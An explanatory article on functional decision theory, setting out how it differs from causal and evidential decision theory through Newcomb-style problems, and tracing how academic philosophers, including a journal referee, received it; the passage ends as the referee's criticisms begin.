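# Functional decision theory and its reception by academic philosophers as a test of alignment theory

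## What is functional decision theory, and how does it differ from its rivals?

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They presented it as a rival to causal decision theory and evidential decision theory, which have divided philosophers for decades. Under FDT, an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of the mathematical function that produces her decision, wherever that function is computed. The three theories agree about most everyday choices. They differ when something correlates with the agent's act but was not caused by it, and the usual example is another person's accurate prediction of what she will do.

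Yudkowsky and Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation in Berkeley, California, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2001, according to Edge's profile *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*. MIRI studies AI alignment, the problem of making very capable AI systems act in line with human interests. Much of its theoretical work belongs to agent foundations, research on what ideal or well-understood reasoning and choice would be. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) counts decision theory as a necessary part of that research. FDT is a claim about any agent who chooses, human or artificial. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI (2021) explained that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote for mainstream philosophers and hoped to begin closing the gap between those philosophers and MIRI's circle, so they stated the theory in the philosophers'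 terms, beginning with expected utility.

### Three ways to compute expected utility

An agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, which measures how much she wants it. For each act open to her she multiplies the utility of every outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products. She then picks the act with the highest total. A bet with an even chance of $100 and of nothing has an expected value of $50, so she should prefer it to a certain $40 if dollars measure what she cares about. Yudkowsky and Soares let dollars stand for utility throughout, and the examples below do the same. The general formula is

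EU(a) = Σ P(o, supposing a) × U(o)

where a is an act, o runs over the possible outcomes and U(o) is the utility of o.

Advocates of all three theories accept this formula but disagree about how to interpret "supposing a". The agent has not acted yet, so she has to imagine doing a, and she can do so in more than one way. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a sensible agent who may pick up only one of two banknotes, a $1 or a $100. An observer who *learns* that she took the $1 may infer that she had a good reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who pays $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she *were* to take the $1, with her surroundings as they are, she would end up with less money than if she took the $100.

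Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the supposition as something the agent might learn. She should choose the act that it would be best to learn she had performed, and the weights are ordinary conditional probabilities:

EDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of o given that she does a. Every correlation between her act and the outcome counts, whatever its source.

In causal decision theory (CDT) she should choose the act whose causal effects she expects to be best:

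CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal reasoning. The agent needs a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, she sets the variable for her act to a, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged. A correlation that exists only because the act and the outcome share an earlier cause then no longer affects the sum. Philosophers often do without the graph. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, sums over "dependency hypotheses", each a complete specification of how the things the agent cares about might depend on what she does. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the choice makes no difference to their cases, so long as both versions agree on which things are causally independent.

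FDT has the same shape as CDT, with the intervention in a different place:

FDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(F = a)) × U(o)

F stands for the output of the agent's decision function, given her beliefs and what she has observed. A causal agent imagines her body doing something else while her surroundings stay fixed, whereas an FDT agent imagines her reasoning reaching a different conclusion, along with changes in everything that depends on it. Soares and Ben Levinstein (2017) sum up this advice in *Cheating Death in Damascus*: "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." An FDT agent's graph therefore needs arrows for logical dependence as well as for causes.

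If the agent's act correlates only with things that it causes, the three sums are equal. The two older formulas are also open to revision. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) rebuilds EDT and CDT from structural equation models, a standard tool of causal inference, to define both unambiguously. He then uses the same tools to propose another theory.

### Newcomb's problem

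Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the case that best separates CDT from the other two. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right in 99% of such cases has already forecast the agent's choice and left. She put the million in box B if and only if she expected the agent to one-box.

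An evidential agent asks how much money each act would lead her to expect:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for her one-boxing, which must be a slip, since they give $990,000 when an FDT agent does the same sum.)

A causal agent starts from the fact that the predictor has gone. Nothing the agent does now can put money into box B or take it out. Let p be her probability that the box is full. When she supposes an intervention on her act, p stays where it is:

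One-boxing: p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every value of p. Philosophers call this a dominance argument, because one option pays more whether or not box B is empty. The causal agent therefore takes both boxes. A good predictor will have foreseen this, so she typically finds box B empty and leaves with $1,000. Causal decision theorists do not regard this as a refutation. They hold that she got as much as she could once box B was empty, in a game whose organiser rewards irrational people.

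An FDT agent one-boxes. She calculates the same expected payoffs as the evidential agent, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, but she reasons differently. She first supposes that her decision function outputs "one box". In that case the predictor, who reasoned about the same function, has probably filled box B. She then supposes that it outputs "two boxes", in which case the predictor has probably left box B empty. She agrees with the causal agent about the physics of the situation, including that her choice does not affect the past, but she denies that she should hold the prediction fixed while varying the output it predicted.

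### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the link between choice and prediction with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which may differ in design. If someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each and the first displays 7336, an onlooker can be fairly sure that the second does too. Neither machine acts on the other, but both compute the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends subjunctively on that function. A fault in one calculator would weaken the link without removing it, and a predictor's 1% error rate has the same effect.

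They argue that this dependence can't be reduced to ordinary causation. Any two calculators on Earth share a history of engineering, but if humans and aliens at opposite ends of the universe had each discovered arithmetic and built calculators, the displays would still match, with no shared history to explain it. On their account, causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe in Paris who copies down what a calculator displays depends on it both causally and subjunctively, because a different display would have led her to write something different. A coincidental match is not subjunctive dependence. If the calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would have left the one in Tokyo pink.

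In Newcomb's problem, the predictor is like the distant calculator. She has a model of the agent, in her head or on a computer, and it reaches the same answer as the agent for the same reason. How the predictor works therefore matters to an FDT agent. Soares and Levinstein describe a variant in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and a blue-eyed agent knows that the predictor considered only eye colour. The prediction then does not depend on the agent's reasoning, so an FDT agent takes both boxes.

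This selectiveness separates FDT from EDT. Philosophers have usually tested EDT on Brian Skyrms's smoking lesion problem, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. On the standard account, an evidential agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A causal agent smokes, and so does an FDT agent, because tumours do not contain models of her decision. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless think the problem is confused because it requires an agent who does not know her own desires, and they advise philosophers to abandon it.

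They put more weight on a case they call XOR blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor learns whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter only if exactly one of these holds: there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or there are termites and she will not pay. When the letter arrives, an evidential agent pays, because paying is proof that the house has no termites and refusing is proof that it does. A causal agent refuses because paying cannot affect whether the house has termites. An FDT agent also refuses, but she considers a different counterfactual. If her function had output "pay", the predictor would have sent the letter in other circumstances, and the state of the house would have been the same.

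### Why the theory needs counterpossibles

The comparison with arithmetic raises a difficulty for FDT. The sum of 6288 and 1048 could not have been anything other than 7336, and a function that outputs "one box" on a given input likewise does so by logical necessity. Yet an FDT agent who is going to one-box must ask what would happen if the function had output "two boxes" on that same input. Unlike an ordinary counterfactual supposition, such as that it had rained, this one describes no way things could have gone. A supposition that something logically or mathematically impossible is true is called a *counterpossible*, and philosophers have no agreed account of how to reason with one.

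Yudkowsky and Soares consider avoiding the impossible supposition by having the agent ask what would happen if she used a *different* function, which is at least possible. But the predictor forecast the function she actually has. If she imagines replacing only her own function, the forecast doesn't change, and she is reasoning as causal decision theory recommends. For the forecast to change too, she must imagine the predictor forecasting her actual function as if it behaved like another one, which again means supposing something impossible.

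Yudkowsky and Soares first write FDT with an operator that would revise the agent's beliefs to fit the truth of any logical sentence. The agent could then ask, for instance, how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They concede that it is not clear how to define such an operator, so the formula they adopt instead takes the graph of logical dependences as an input, just as the formula for CDT takes a causal graph. Pearl worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but there is no such method for logical structure, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Soares and Levinstein add that predictors rarely run an exact copy of anyone, so FDT also needs a measure of how similar two algorithms must be before their outputs vary together.

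MIRI's researchers had worked on the problem for some time. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* presents one approach based on graphical models and another based on searching for proofs. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the remaining problem as technical. They observe that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, though its falsity may well be a contradiction, and that ordinary people have some skill at noticing when others are predicting them. This is a reason to expect useful rules of thumb, but it does not supply the missing theory. Until someone does, anyone who wants an answer from the formula must first decide which things in the world depend on the agent's function.

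### The transparent boxes

In Newcomb's original problem, FDT and EDT lead to the same choice. In Gary Drescher's 2006 variant, FDT leads to a different choice from both its rivals. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor put $1,000,000 in Box B if and only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

A causal agent compares $1,001,000 for taking both boxes with $1,000,000 for taking one, and takes both. An evidential agent does the same. She has already seen the million, so her choice is no longer evidence of whether it is there, and she has lost her earlier reason to take only one box. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people who consider the case think taking both boxes is rational. An FDT agent takes only box B and leaves the visible $1,000 behind.

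The reason lies in how she uses her observation. The other two agents condition on what they see, which removes from their calculations every situation in which box B is empty. The FDT agent uses the observation to pick out *which* output to vary. The question becomes what follows if her function, given the sight of a full box, outputs "one box" or "two boxes". The predictor asked the same question before she filled anything, so in the agent's supposition the contents of the box are open again. Assume that on seeing an empty box B she would take the $1,000 from box A, as she should. Then:

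One-boxing on sight of a full box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Two-boxing on sight of a full box: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The small second term in the upper line covers the cases where the predictor wrongly leaves box B empty and the agent settles for box A. In the lower line, the predictor is usually right, so an agent whose function outputs "two boxes" usually sees an empty box B. An agent who sees the million in front of her rejects two-boxing because, if her function output "two boxes", she would probably be looking at an empty box. Yudkowsky and Soares call such conclusions odd, but defend them.

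Part of their defence is a comparison with Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she is going to pay $1,000 on arrival. Nothing can enforce the promise, but the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once safe in the city, a causal or an evidential agent has no reason to pay, so the driver, who can tell this in advance, leaves her to die. An FDT agent pays and gets the lift. The problem has the same structure as the transparent boxes, with rescue in place of the million, yet many people who would take both boxes feel that a rational hitchhiker pays. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions that depend so much on how a story is told deserve little trust. A reader could instead suspect that gratitude, or the duty to keep a promise, explains the intuition about the hitchhiker.

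### From updateless to functional decision theory

The idea of choosing by what would have been best before one observed anything is older than FDT. It goes back to LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky started in February 2009. There, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asked readers to imagine being a decision algorithm with source code S that receives an input X. The algorithm should choose its output by considering what would follow, in every program that contains S or a logical equivalent, if S returned that output on X. This procedure has no separate step for updating probabilities on observations, hence the later name updateless decision theory (UDT). LessWrong's *updateless decision theory* now defines the best agent as the one with the best *policy*, a complete mapping from observations to actions, judged by the beliefs she held before observing anything.

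Dai's first example was counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had posted that March, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks the agent for $100. On tails, she pays the agent $10,000 if she predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If the predictor is reliable, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 before the toss. After heads, paying only loses the agent $100, but an updateless agent still pays.

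When Dai posted, Yudkowsky already had an unpublished theory of his own, timeless decision theory. Within a week, he summarized it in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009) as choosing as though one controlled the logical output of an abstract computation. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) gave the full account and argued for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and for mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. According to Bensinger, MIRI's researchers dropped the theory in favor of FDT and UDT because an agent who follows timeless decision theory refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

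The name FDT appeared in March 2017, when MIRI announced *Cheating Death in Damascus* in the post *New paper*. The longer paper by Yudkowsky and Soares came out that October. MIRI described FDT as a generalization of Dai's theory, and Bensinger calls it an umbrella term for UDT-style approaches. He says the name was changed because "UDT" had come to mean too many different things and seemed less likely to catch on.

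Dai did not fully agree with the result. Soares recalled, in a comment that Bensinger quotes, that Dai rejected the emphasis on causal-style graphs, hoped for a method based on conditional probabilities instead, and declined to be a co-author partly for that reason. MIRI's researchers also disagree about what the term covers. Bensinger understands FDT as updateless, while his colleague Abram Demski holds that it may or may not be. The formula that Yudkowsky and Soares gave to philosophers is a simplified version in which the agent chooses single acts. They say in footnotes that they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, but that they used single acts for ease of exposition because they think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

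### The claim about fair problems

Their central argument for FDT is that agents who follow it do better. They measure a theory by the utility its followers could expect on average if they faced a dilemma repeatedly, and they compare the theories over a series of cases, among them these:

| Problem | CDT agent | EDT agent | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | takes both boxes | takes one box | takes one box |
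| Transparent boxes, both full | takes both boxes | takes both boxes | takes one box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in the city | refuses to pay | refuses to pay | pays |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| Smoking lesion | smokes | refrains | smokes |
| XOR blackmail | refuses to pay | pays | refuses to pay |

FDT's proponents claim that it appears to be superior to CDT and EDT in all "fair" problems, meaning those in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They limit the claim to fair problems because anyone can devise a game that the followers of a given theory will lose, for instance by paying $1,000,000 to exactly those people who follow EDT. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor responds to what the agent will take, however she reached her decision.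 Philosophers dispute the claim that FDT agents do better, and *When to take one box, when to take two* did so as recently as August 2026.

Yudkowsky and Soares think such problems are more than curiosities. Suppose that voting costs each of ten people $1,000 in effort, and that each will gain $1,000,000 if and only if all ten vote. Ten agents who follow causal decision theory, and know that the others do too, will stay at home unless they already expect the others to vote. Ten FDT agents will vote, because they recognise that they are all reasoning in the same way.

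Yudkowsky and Soares offer the claim about fair problems as a conjecture supported by worked examples, because they have no formal definition of fairness from which to prove it. One of their footnotes shows why fairness is hard to define. In a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of an FDT agent, an FDT agent always loses, while followers of other theories may escape. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this game as intuitively unfair to the FDT agent. They would rather compare the FDT agent's result with that of a causal agent who has to act differently from a copy of a causal agent. They do not know how to turn that intuition into a general rule, but they report that they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair dilemma in which FDT loses to a rival.

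## What became of the theory in philosophy journals and in the literature since?

Yudkowsky and Soares posted *Functional Decision Theory* in October 2017 on arXiv, a public server for papers that need not be peer reviewed. MIRI announced it on 22 October, and a revised version followed in May 2018. Yudkowsky and Soares also submitted the paper to a philosophy journal, but the editors rejected it. The *Journal of Philosophy* did publish *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a defence of the same theory by Levinstein and Soares, in May 2020.

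### The submission and the rejection

Nearly all the public information about the submission comes from Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory. He refereed the paper and then published his main complaints in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*, which had reader comments by January 2019. He did not name the journal. By his account, Yudkowsky and Soares had already revised the manuscript once when he read it. He recommended that the editors accept a resubmission with major revisions, but they rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after the earlier round. Schwarz found their decision understandable.

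He normally keeps his reports private, but he made an exception because Yudkowsky and Soares are well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory has had trouble gaining ground inside it. He thinks the theory is wrong, but he says he did not withhold approval for that reason, since the papers that journals publish rarely convince him either. His complaints to the editors were about the paper's clarity, its arguments and its treatment of earlier work. He granted that it made a significant point, and he thought a journal could probably have published it after a few more rounds of major revision.

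Schwarz added that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, and he denied that the editors rejected this one because its authors were outsiders. He can vouch for his own reasons, but his account of the editors' decision is secondhand.

As of October 2026, no journal appears to have published the paper. Schwarz's post *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, which readers were discussing in April 2023, still cited it as an arXiv preprint, as did the editors who debated the theory's Wikipedia entry in January 2025.

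### *Cheating Death in Damascus*

Levinstein is an academic decision theorist. When MIRI announced his paper with Soares in March 2017, it listed his affiliations as Rutgers University and the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. A draft was public seven months before the longer paper and took three more years to reach print. The paper with Soares did not begin as a repaired version of the manuscript that Schwarz refereed.

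In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a manuscript prepared for anonymous review, Levinstein and Soares concede that intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided to settle whether causal decision theory is correct. They look instead for problems in which they expect nearly everyone to agree that it goes wrong.

They start from a puzzle that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978. Death, a perfect predictor, tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay where she is or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death predicted her choice yesterday and must go to the city he predicted, whatever she does now. She values her life at $1,000 and survives only if she and Death end up in different cities.

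A causal agent has trouble making up her mind. Suppose she is 90% confident that she will stay, and so 90% confident that Death will be in Damascus. Because her choice does not cause Death's location, she holds that probability fixed while she compares her options:

Staying: 0.9 × $0 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $100

Fleeing: 0.9 × $999 + 0.1 × (−$1) = $899

Fleeing looks much better at first, but as she leans toward it, she becomes more confident that Death has gone to Aleppo, and staying starts to look better again. James Joyce, a leading defender of causal decision theory, holds that she should keep revising her beliefs until the two options look equally good. With these payoffs, she stops when she is 50.05% confident of staying, and Joyce then permits her to do either. Levinstein and Soares object that she will therefore sometimes pay a dollar to travel to a city where she knows she will die. An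 FDT agent supposes that Death will be wherever her decision function sends her, so she concludes that she can't escape and stays in Damascus to save the dollar.

In a variant from Arif Ahmed, a defender of evidential decision theory, fleeing is now free, and a stranger offers to sell the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land, so she has an even chance of surviving if she lets it choose her city. Joyce's causal agent turns the offer down. Whatever she believes about where Death is, she calculates that at least one of the two cities has an expected value of $500 or more, while the coin is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. Without the coin she is certain to die. An FDT agent buys the coin because she expects $499 if she buys it and nothing if she refuses.

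Levinstein and Soares admit in a footnote that some other version of causal decision theory might recommend the coin. They devised a further problem, Death on Olympus, to catch every standard version. The agent can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on the mountain she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501. Her net payoffs are as follows:

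| | Death goes to Aleppo | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| She goes to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| She stays in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| She climbs Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Climbing pays less than either of the other options in every column. A causal agent treats Death's location as settled, so she never climbs. She goes to one of the cities, finds Death there and gets nothing. An FDT agent considers only the cells in which Death has predicted her correctly, which are worth $0, $0 and $500, so she climbs the mountain.

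Levinstein and Soares regard these verdicts as relatively unambiguous, but causal decision theorists need not agree. Death on Olympus has the structure of Newcomb's problem. The recommended act is worse in every state of the world, and looks better only to someone who treats the prediction as varying with her choice. A philosopher who is content to take both boxes may also be content to stay off the mountain. Schwarz made a similar point about Ahmed's case, which also appeared in the paper he refereed. He wrote that most causal decision theorists would deny that their theory gets the case wrong.

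An evidential agent does as well as an FDT agent in all three problems, since she too treats her choice as evidence of where Death will be. Levinstein and Soares therefore need a separate argument against evidential decision theory. They use XOR blackmail, in which the evidential agent pays $1,000 because paying is evidence that her house has no termites. MIRI's announcement of the paper claimed that FDT "outperforms all earlier theories in utility gained" in every case. That is too strong, because FDT only matches evidential decision theory in the Damascus problems and outperforms it only over the paper's whole set of problems.

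Two further cases concern traits that influence choice. In the first, from Andy Egan, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and she very much wants to live. Levinstein and Soares suggest that being a psychopath is partly a matter of how one would act. If so, whether the agent is a psychopath depends on the output of her decision function, even if she was born one, and an FDT agent does not press the button.

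The second, Joyce's Murder Lesion, is more awkward for the theory. An agent has a tyrant in her sights. A successful shot is worth 10 to her, a miss −30, and holding her fire 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot but makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. Two-thirds of shooters therefore have the lesion, and shooters get about −16.7 on average, while people who hold their fire get 0.

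Levinstein and Soares reply that the story is incomplete. FDT is a fixed mathematical function, so a lesion can't change its output and must affect the agent in some other way. In one possibility they describe, some people have wiring that makes them shoot or abstain whatever FDT recommends, and the lesion affects which wiring a person is likely to have. FDT's advice makes a difference only to people whose wiring leaves the choice open. The lesion is as common among them as in the population at large, so for them shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and FDT recommends it. Levinstein and Soares concede that agents who shoot may still end up worse off on average than those who do not, but they attribute this to factors outside the theory's control. Causal decision theorists say something similar about the empty box in Newcomb's problem, so the reply is hard to reconcile with an argument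 that judges theories by how well their followers do.

### How the two papers differ

The papers share an author, a theory and many examples, but differ most in how much they claim. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a complete alternative to the existing theories. They say that FDT unites decision theory with game theory, never makes an agent worse off for learning something, and removes the need for binding commitments. They also say that it satisfies Joyce's representation theorem, a proof that anyone whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions will act as if maximising expected utility.

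Levinstein and Soares offer what they call a sketch, to be developed in a series of papers. They argue that FDT gets a particular set of cases right, and they choose cases in which they think it is clear what depends on the agent's function. Yudkowsky and Soares treat counterpossibles as a technical difficulty, but Levinstein and Soares admit that FDT will stay underspecified without an account of them or a way round them. But their tone is immodest. The manuscript calls evidential decision theory "fatally flawed" and the causal theorist's view of dependence "hopelessly impoverished", and its abstract says that both theories face "fatal counterexamples". The abstract printed in the *Journal of Philosophy* omits the word "fatal".

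The two papers also differ in their examples. Yudkowsky and Soares give prominence to the transparent boxes and Parfit's hitchhiker, in which an FDT agent gives up $1,000 after she has seen the million or reached safety. Levinstein and Soares leave both problems out of their manuscript. Their readers therefore mostly see FDT in cases where it agrees with one of its established rivals, and sceptics don't have to accept that an agent should turn down money she can see.

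Both papers cite a good deal of philosophy but use it differently. Levinstein and Soares set out Joyce's account of deliberation step by step, present a case that is a problem for it, and then look for one that would be a problem for any standard successor. They also answer the objection that Joyce might raise. Yudkowsky and Soares work mainly from Pearl's graphical version of causal decision theory. They discuss some refinements of the older theories in footnotes and concentrate on explaining their own theory.

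The two papers differ less in their treatment of FDT's forerunners than the rejection might suggest. Both name Wolfgang Spohn, Christopher Meacham and David Gauthier as philosophers with related ideas, and neither says much in its opening discussion about how FDT differs from those ideas. Schwarz complained that the manuscript he saw mentioned neither Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement* nor Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory. The arXiv paper does cite a 1994 article by Gauthier, so either Schwarz had only the book in mind or he read a different version.

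Yudkowsky and Soares were both at MIRI, while Levinstein was a trained philosopher with an academic post. If the *Journal of Philosophy*'s referees saw the anonymised manuscript, they saw neither the authors' names nor the citations that would have identified them. But anyone who searched for the title could have found MIRI's announcement.

Any of these differences might have affected the outcome, as might the choice of journal or referee, and the record is not enough to tell which of them did. It does show that a defence of FDT can pass peer review at a leading philosophy journal.

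### What academic philosophers have written since

Published discussion of the theory is sparse. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* partly to fill the gap. He observed that many people in the rationalist community, the circle around LessWrong, took the theory very seriously, while academic decision theorists did not and, with one exception, had said little about it publicly. He had also read a revised version of Levinstein and Soares's paper, but he mainly criticized the unpublished paper by Yudkowsky and Soares.

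No academic decision theorist is known to have published a paper adopting FDT as the correct theory. *Cheating Death in Damascus* comes closest, but one of its two authors works at MIRI, and the other apparently does not hold the view. The planned series of follow-up papers does not seem to have appeared in philosophy journals.

One academic paper, *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), addresses the theory's central gap, which is the lack of an account of how to reason about impossible suppositions. The eight-page paper appeared in the proceedings of the Amsterdam Colloquium, a conference for logicians, linguists and philosophers of language. People in those fields already study such suppositions, so they are better placed than most decision theorists to say whether FDT can have the account it needs.

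The critics are easier to find, though they have often written on blogs and forums. Ahmed's 2021 book on evidential decision theory is an exception. According to an editor who quoted it in Wikipedia's *Articles for deletion/Functional Decision Theory* (2025), Ahmed noted FDT as a competitor but found its central counterfactuals unclear and saw no settled way to specify them. Levinstein and Soares had taken some of their best material from his random-coin case. *When to take one box, when to take two* also criticizes FDT.

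In January 2019, Schwarz told a commenter that purely selfish FDT agents often do better than purely selfish causal agents on average across a population. But he thought the right test was how agents do in a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, and he expected selfish causal agents to do better on that test. He admitted that he could not prove his test was the better one. In May 2020, replying to a defence of FDT that had circulated on LessWrong, he restated his position as three limited claims: the theory was counterintuitive, he had found the arguments for it unpersuasive, and the paper he read had left it formally underdeveloped and presented it badly.

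Schwarz partly agrees with the theory in his later post, *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. He thinks that someone who knows she will face Newcomb's problem, and can bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor acts, should do so. He has some sympathy for the idea that an ideally rational agent would have this power. But when the time came, such an agent would be carrying out a plan, not making a decision, so her behaviour would not show that one-boxing is a rational choice. He sees FDT as one of a family of theories that generalise this idea, including Fisher's theory and one that Meacham considered in 2010. Each tells the agent to choose whatever an agent who does well would be disposed to choose.

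Schwarz then questions whether it is better to be disposed to one-box. In a game he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a transparent box holds $1,000, and a demon has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if she predicted that the player would take *both* boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new game, so players who would have one-boxed in the original leave with $1,000, and those who would have two-boxed leave with $1,001,000. Schwarz argues that nobody can say which disposition is better without knowing which game is more common.

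Schwarz sees no reason to call Newcomb's Revenge less fair than Newcomb's original problem. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of fairness does provide a reason, since the outcome of Newcomb's Revenge depends on what the agent would do in a different dilemma. But Schwarz had already complained that their notion of fairness seemed made to suit their theory. A reader of his post argued instead that people face something like Newcomb's problem whenever others decide how far to trust them, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and one another, so they seldom face the simple choices about money that these puzzles describe.

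Elsewhere the theory gets only a brief mention. A passage quoted in the Wikipedia debate lists *Cheating Death in Damascus*, after work by Gauthier, Spohn and Roland Poellinger, among several theories that recommend one-boxing. Liu, Hartmann and Price's *Editorial to “Decision theory and the future of AI”* introduced an issue of the philosophy journal *Synthese* on a subject close to MIRI's concerns. The issue is a sign of philosophers' interest in decision theory for artificial agents, but that topic is much wider than FDT, so the issue's existence is not evidence that its contributors accepted or rejected the theory.

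The debate over deleting Wikipedia's article on FDT gives a rough idea of how little independent coverage there was. An editor proposed the deletion on 21 January 2025 because the article relied on preprints and blog posts. Earlier requests for better sources had produced none. Two other editors looked for independent works that discussed the theory at length, and neither found enough. One of them also noticed that a *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry cited in the article did not mention FDT, Yudkowsky or Soares. An administrator deleted the article a week after the proposal. Three people searching for a few days can miss things, and nobody brought up the Amsterdam paper, which had gone online the month before. The deletion has no bearing on whether the theory is sound, because Wikipedia's rule concerns how much others have written about a subject.

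### How many philosophers accept the theory?

In June 2026 a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog published *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. The post originally put the number of academic decision theorists who adopt FDT at one, meaning Levinstein. The blogger then corrected it, writing that he now believed the number was "literally zero" because Levinstein does not accept the theory.

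The correction means that the only academic philosopher to have defended FDT in a leading journal may not believe it. That would not be improper, since philosophers often develop a position because they think it deserves a hearing, and the manuscript's stated aim of giving a sketch is consistent with that. But the correction rests on the word of the blogger, who does not quote Levinstein or say how he learned Levinstein's opinion.

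The larger claim has some support. MacAskill had described the same divide between academics and the rationalist community, and the published record contains critics but no clear academic convert. But neither MacAskill nor the blogger conducted a survey, and most decision theorists have published nothing about FDT. They may reject it, be indifferent to it or not know about it. The blogger himself softens the claim near the end of his post, saying that academic philosophers who hear of FDT "nearly always" think it is wrong.

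He also says that academics have answered the theory with papers explaining their reasons. MacAskill's description fits the record better. There have been a few substantial criticisms, several of them on blogs and forums, and very little in journals. Academic philosophers have written more about related theories such as Gauthier's and Spohn's, and the blogger may be counting that work when he says that they already know ideas of this kind.

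FDT seems to appeal more to people outside the profession. The blogger reports that many laypeople who hear about decision theory adopt something like FDT, and Schwarz noticed the same tendency in his undergraduate class. Few of the students who favoured one-boxing reasoned as evidential decision theorists. After some discussion, many of these one-boxers agreed that their reasons also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent, which FDT recommends and evidential decision theory does not.

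One reply to the June post objected that the blogger was counting the wrong people. The commenter wrote that many of the most accomplished philosophers now work at least partly at AI laboratories and other research organisations outside universities, and that a good share of them accept some form of FDT. The commenter gave no names or figures. The group as described would also include people at MIRI, where the theory originated, so some agreement is to be expected.

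The two claims could both be true, because the blogger was counting academic decision theorists who hold FDT, while the commenter was counting philosophers in industry who hold some version of it. If the name is used as Bensinger uses it, for updateless approaches in general, it would cover many more views than the theory Yudkowsky and Soares submitted to a journal. A poll could settle the matter by asking both groups which theory they accept and what they would do in the transparent-box problem, but neither the blogger nor the commenter cites one.

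## What did the journal referee find wrong with the paper?

Schwarz separated his disagreement with FDT from his judgement that the paper was unfit to publish in its current form. He thought a philosophy paper should make a significant point, make it clearly, place itself correctly in the existing literature, and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He found that this paper met only the first of these standards.

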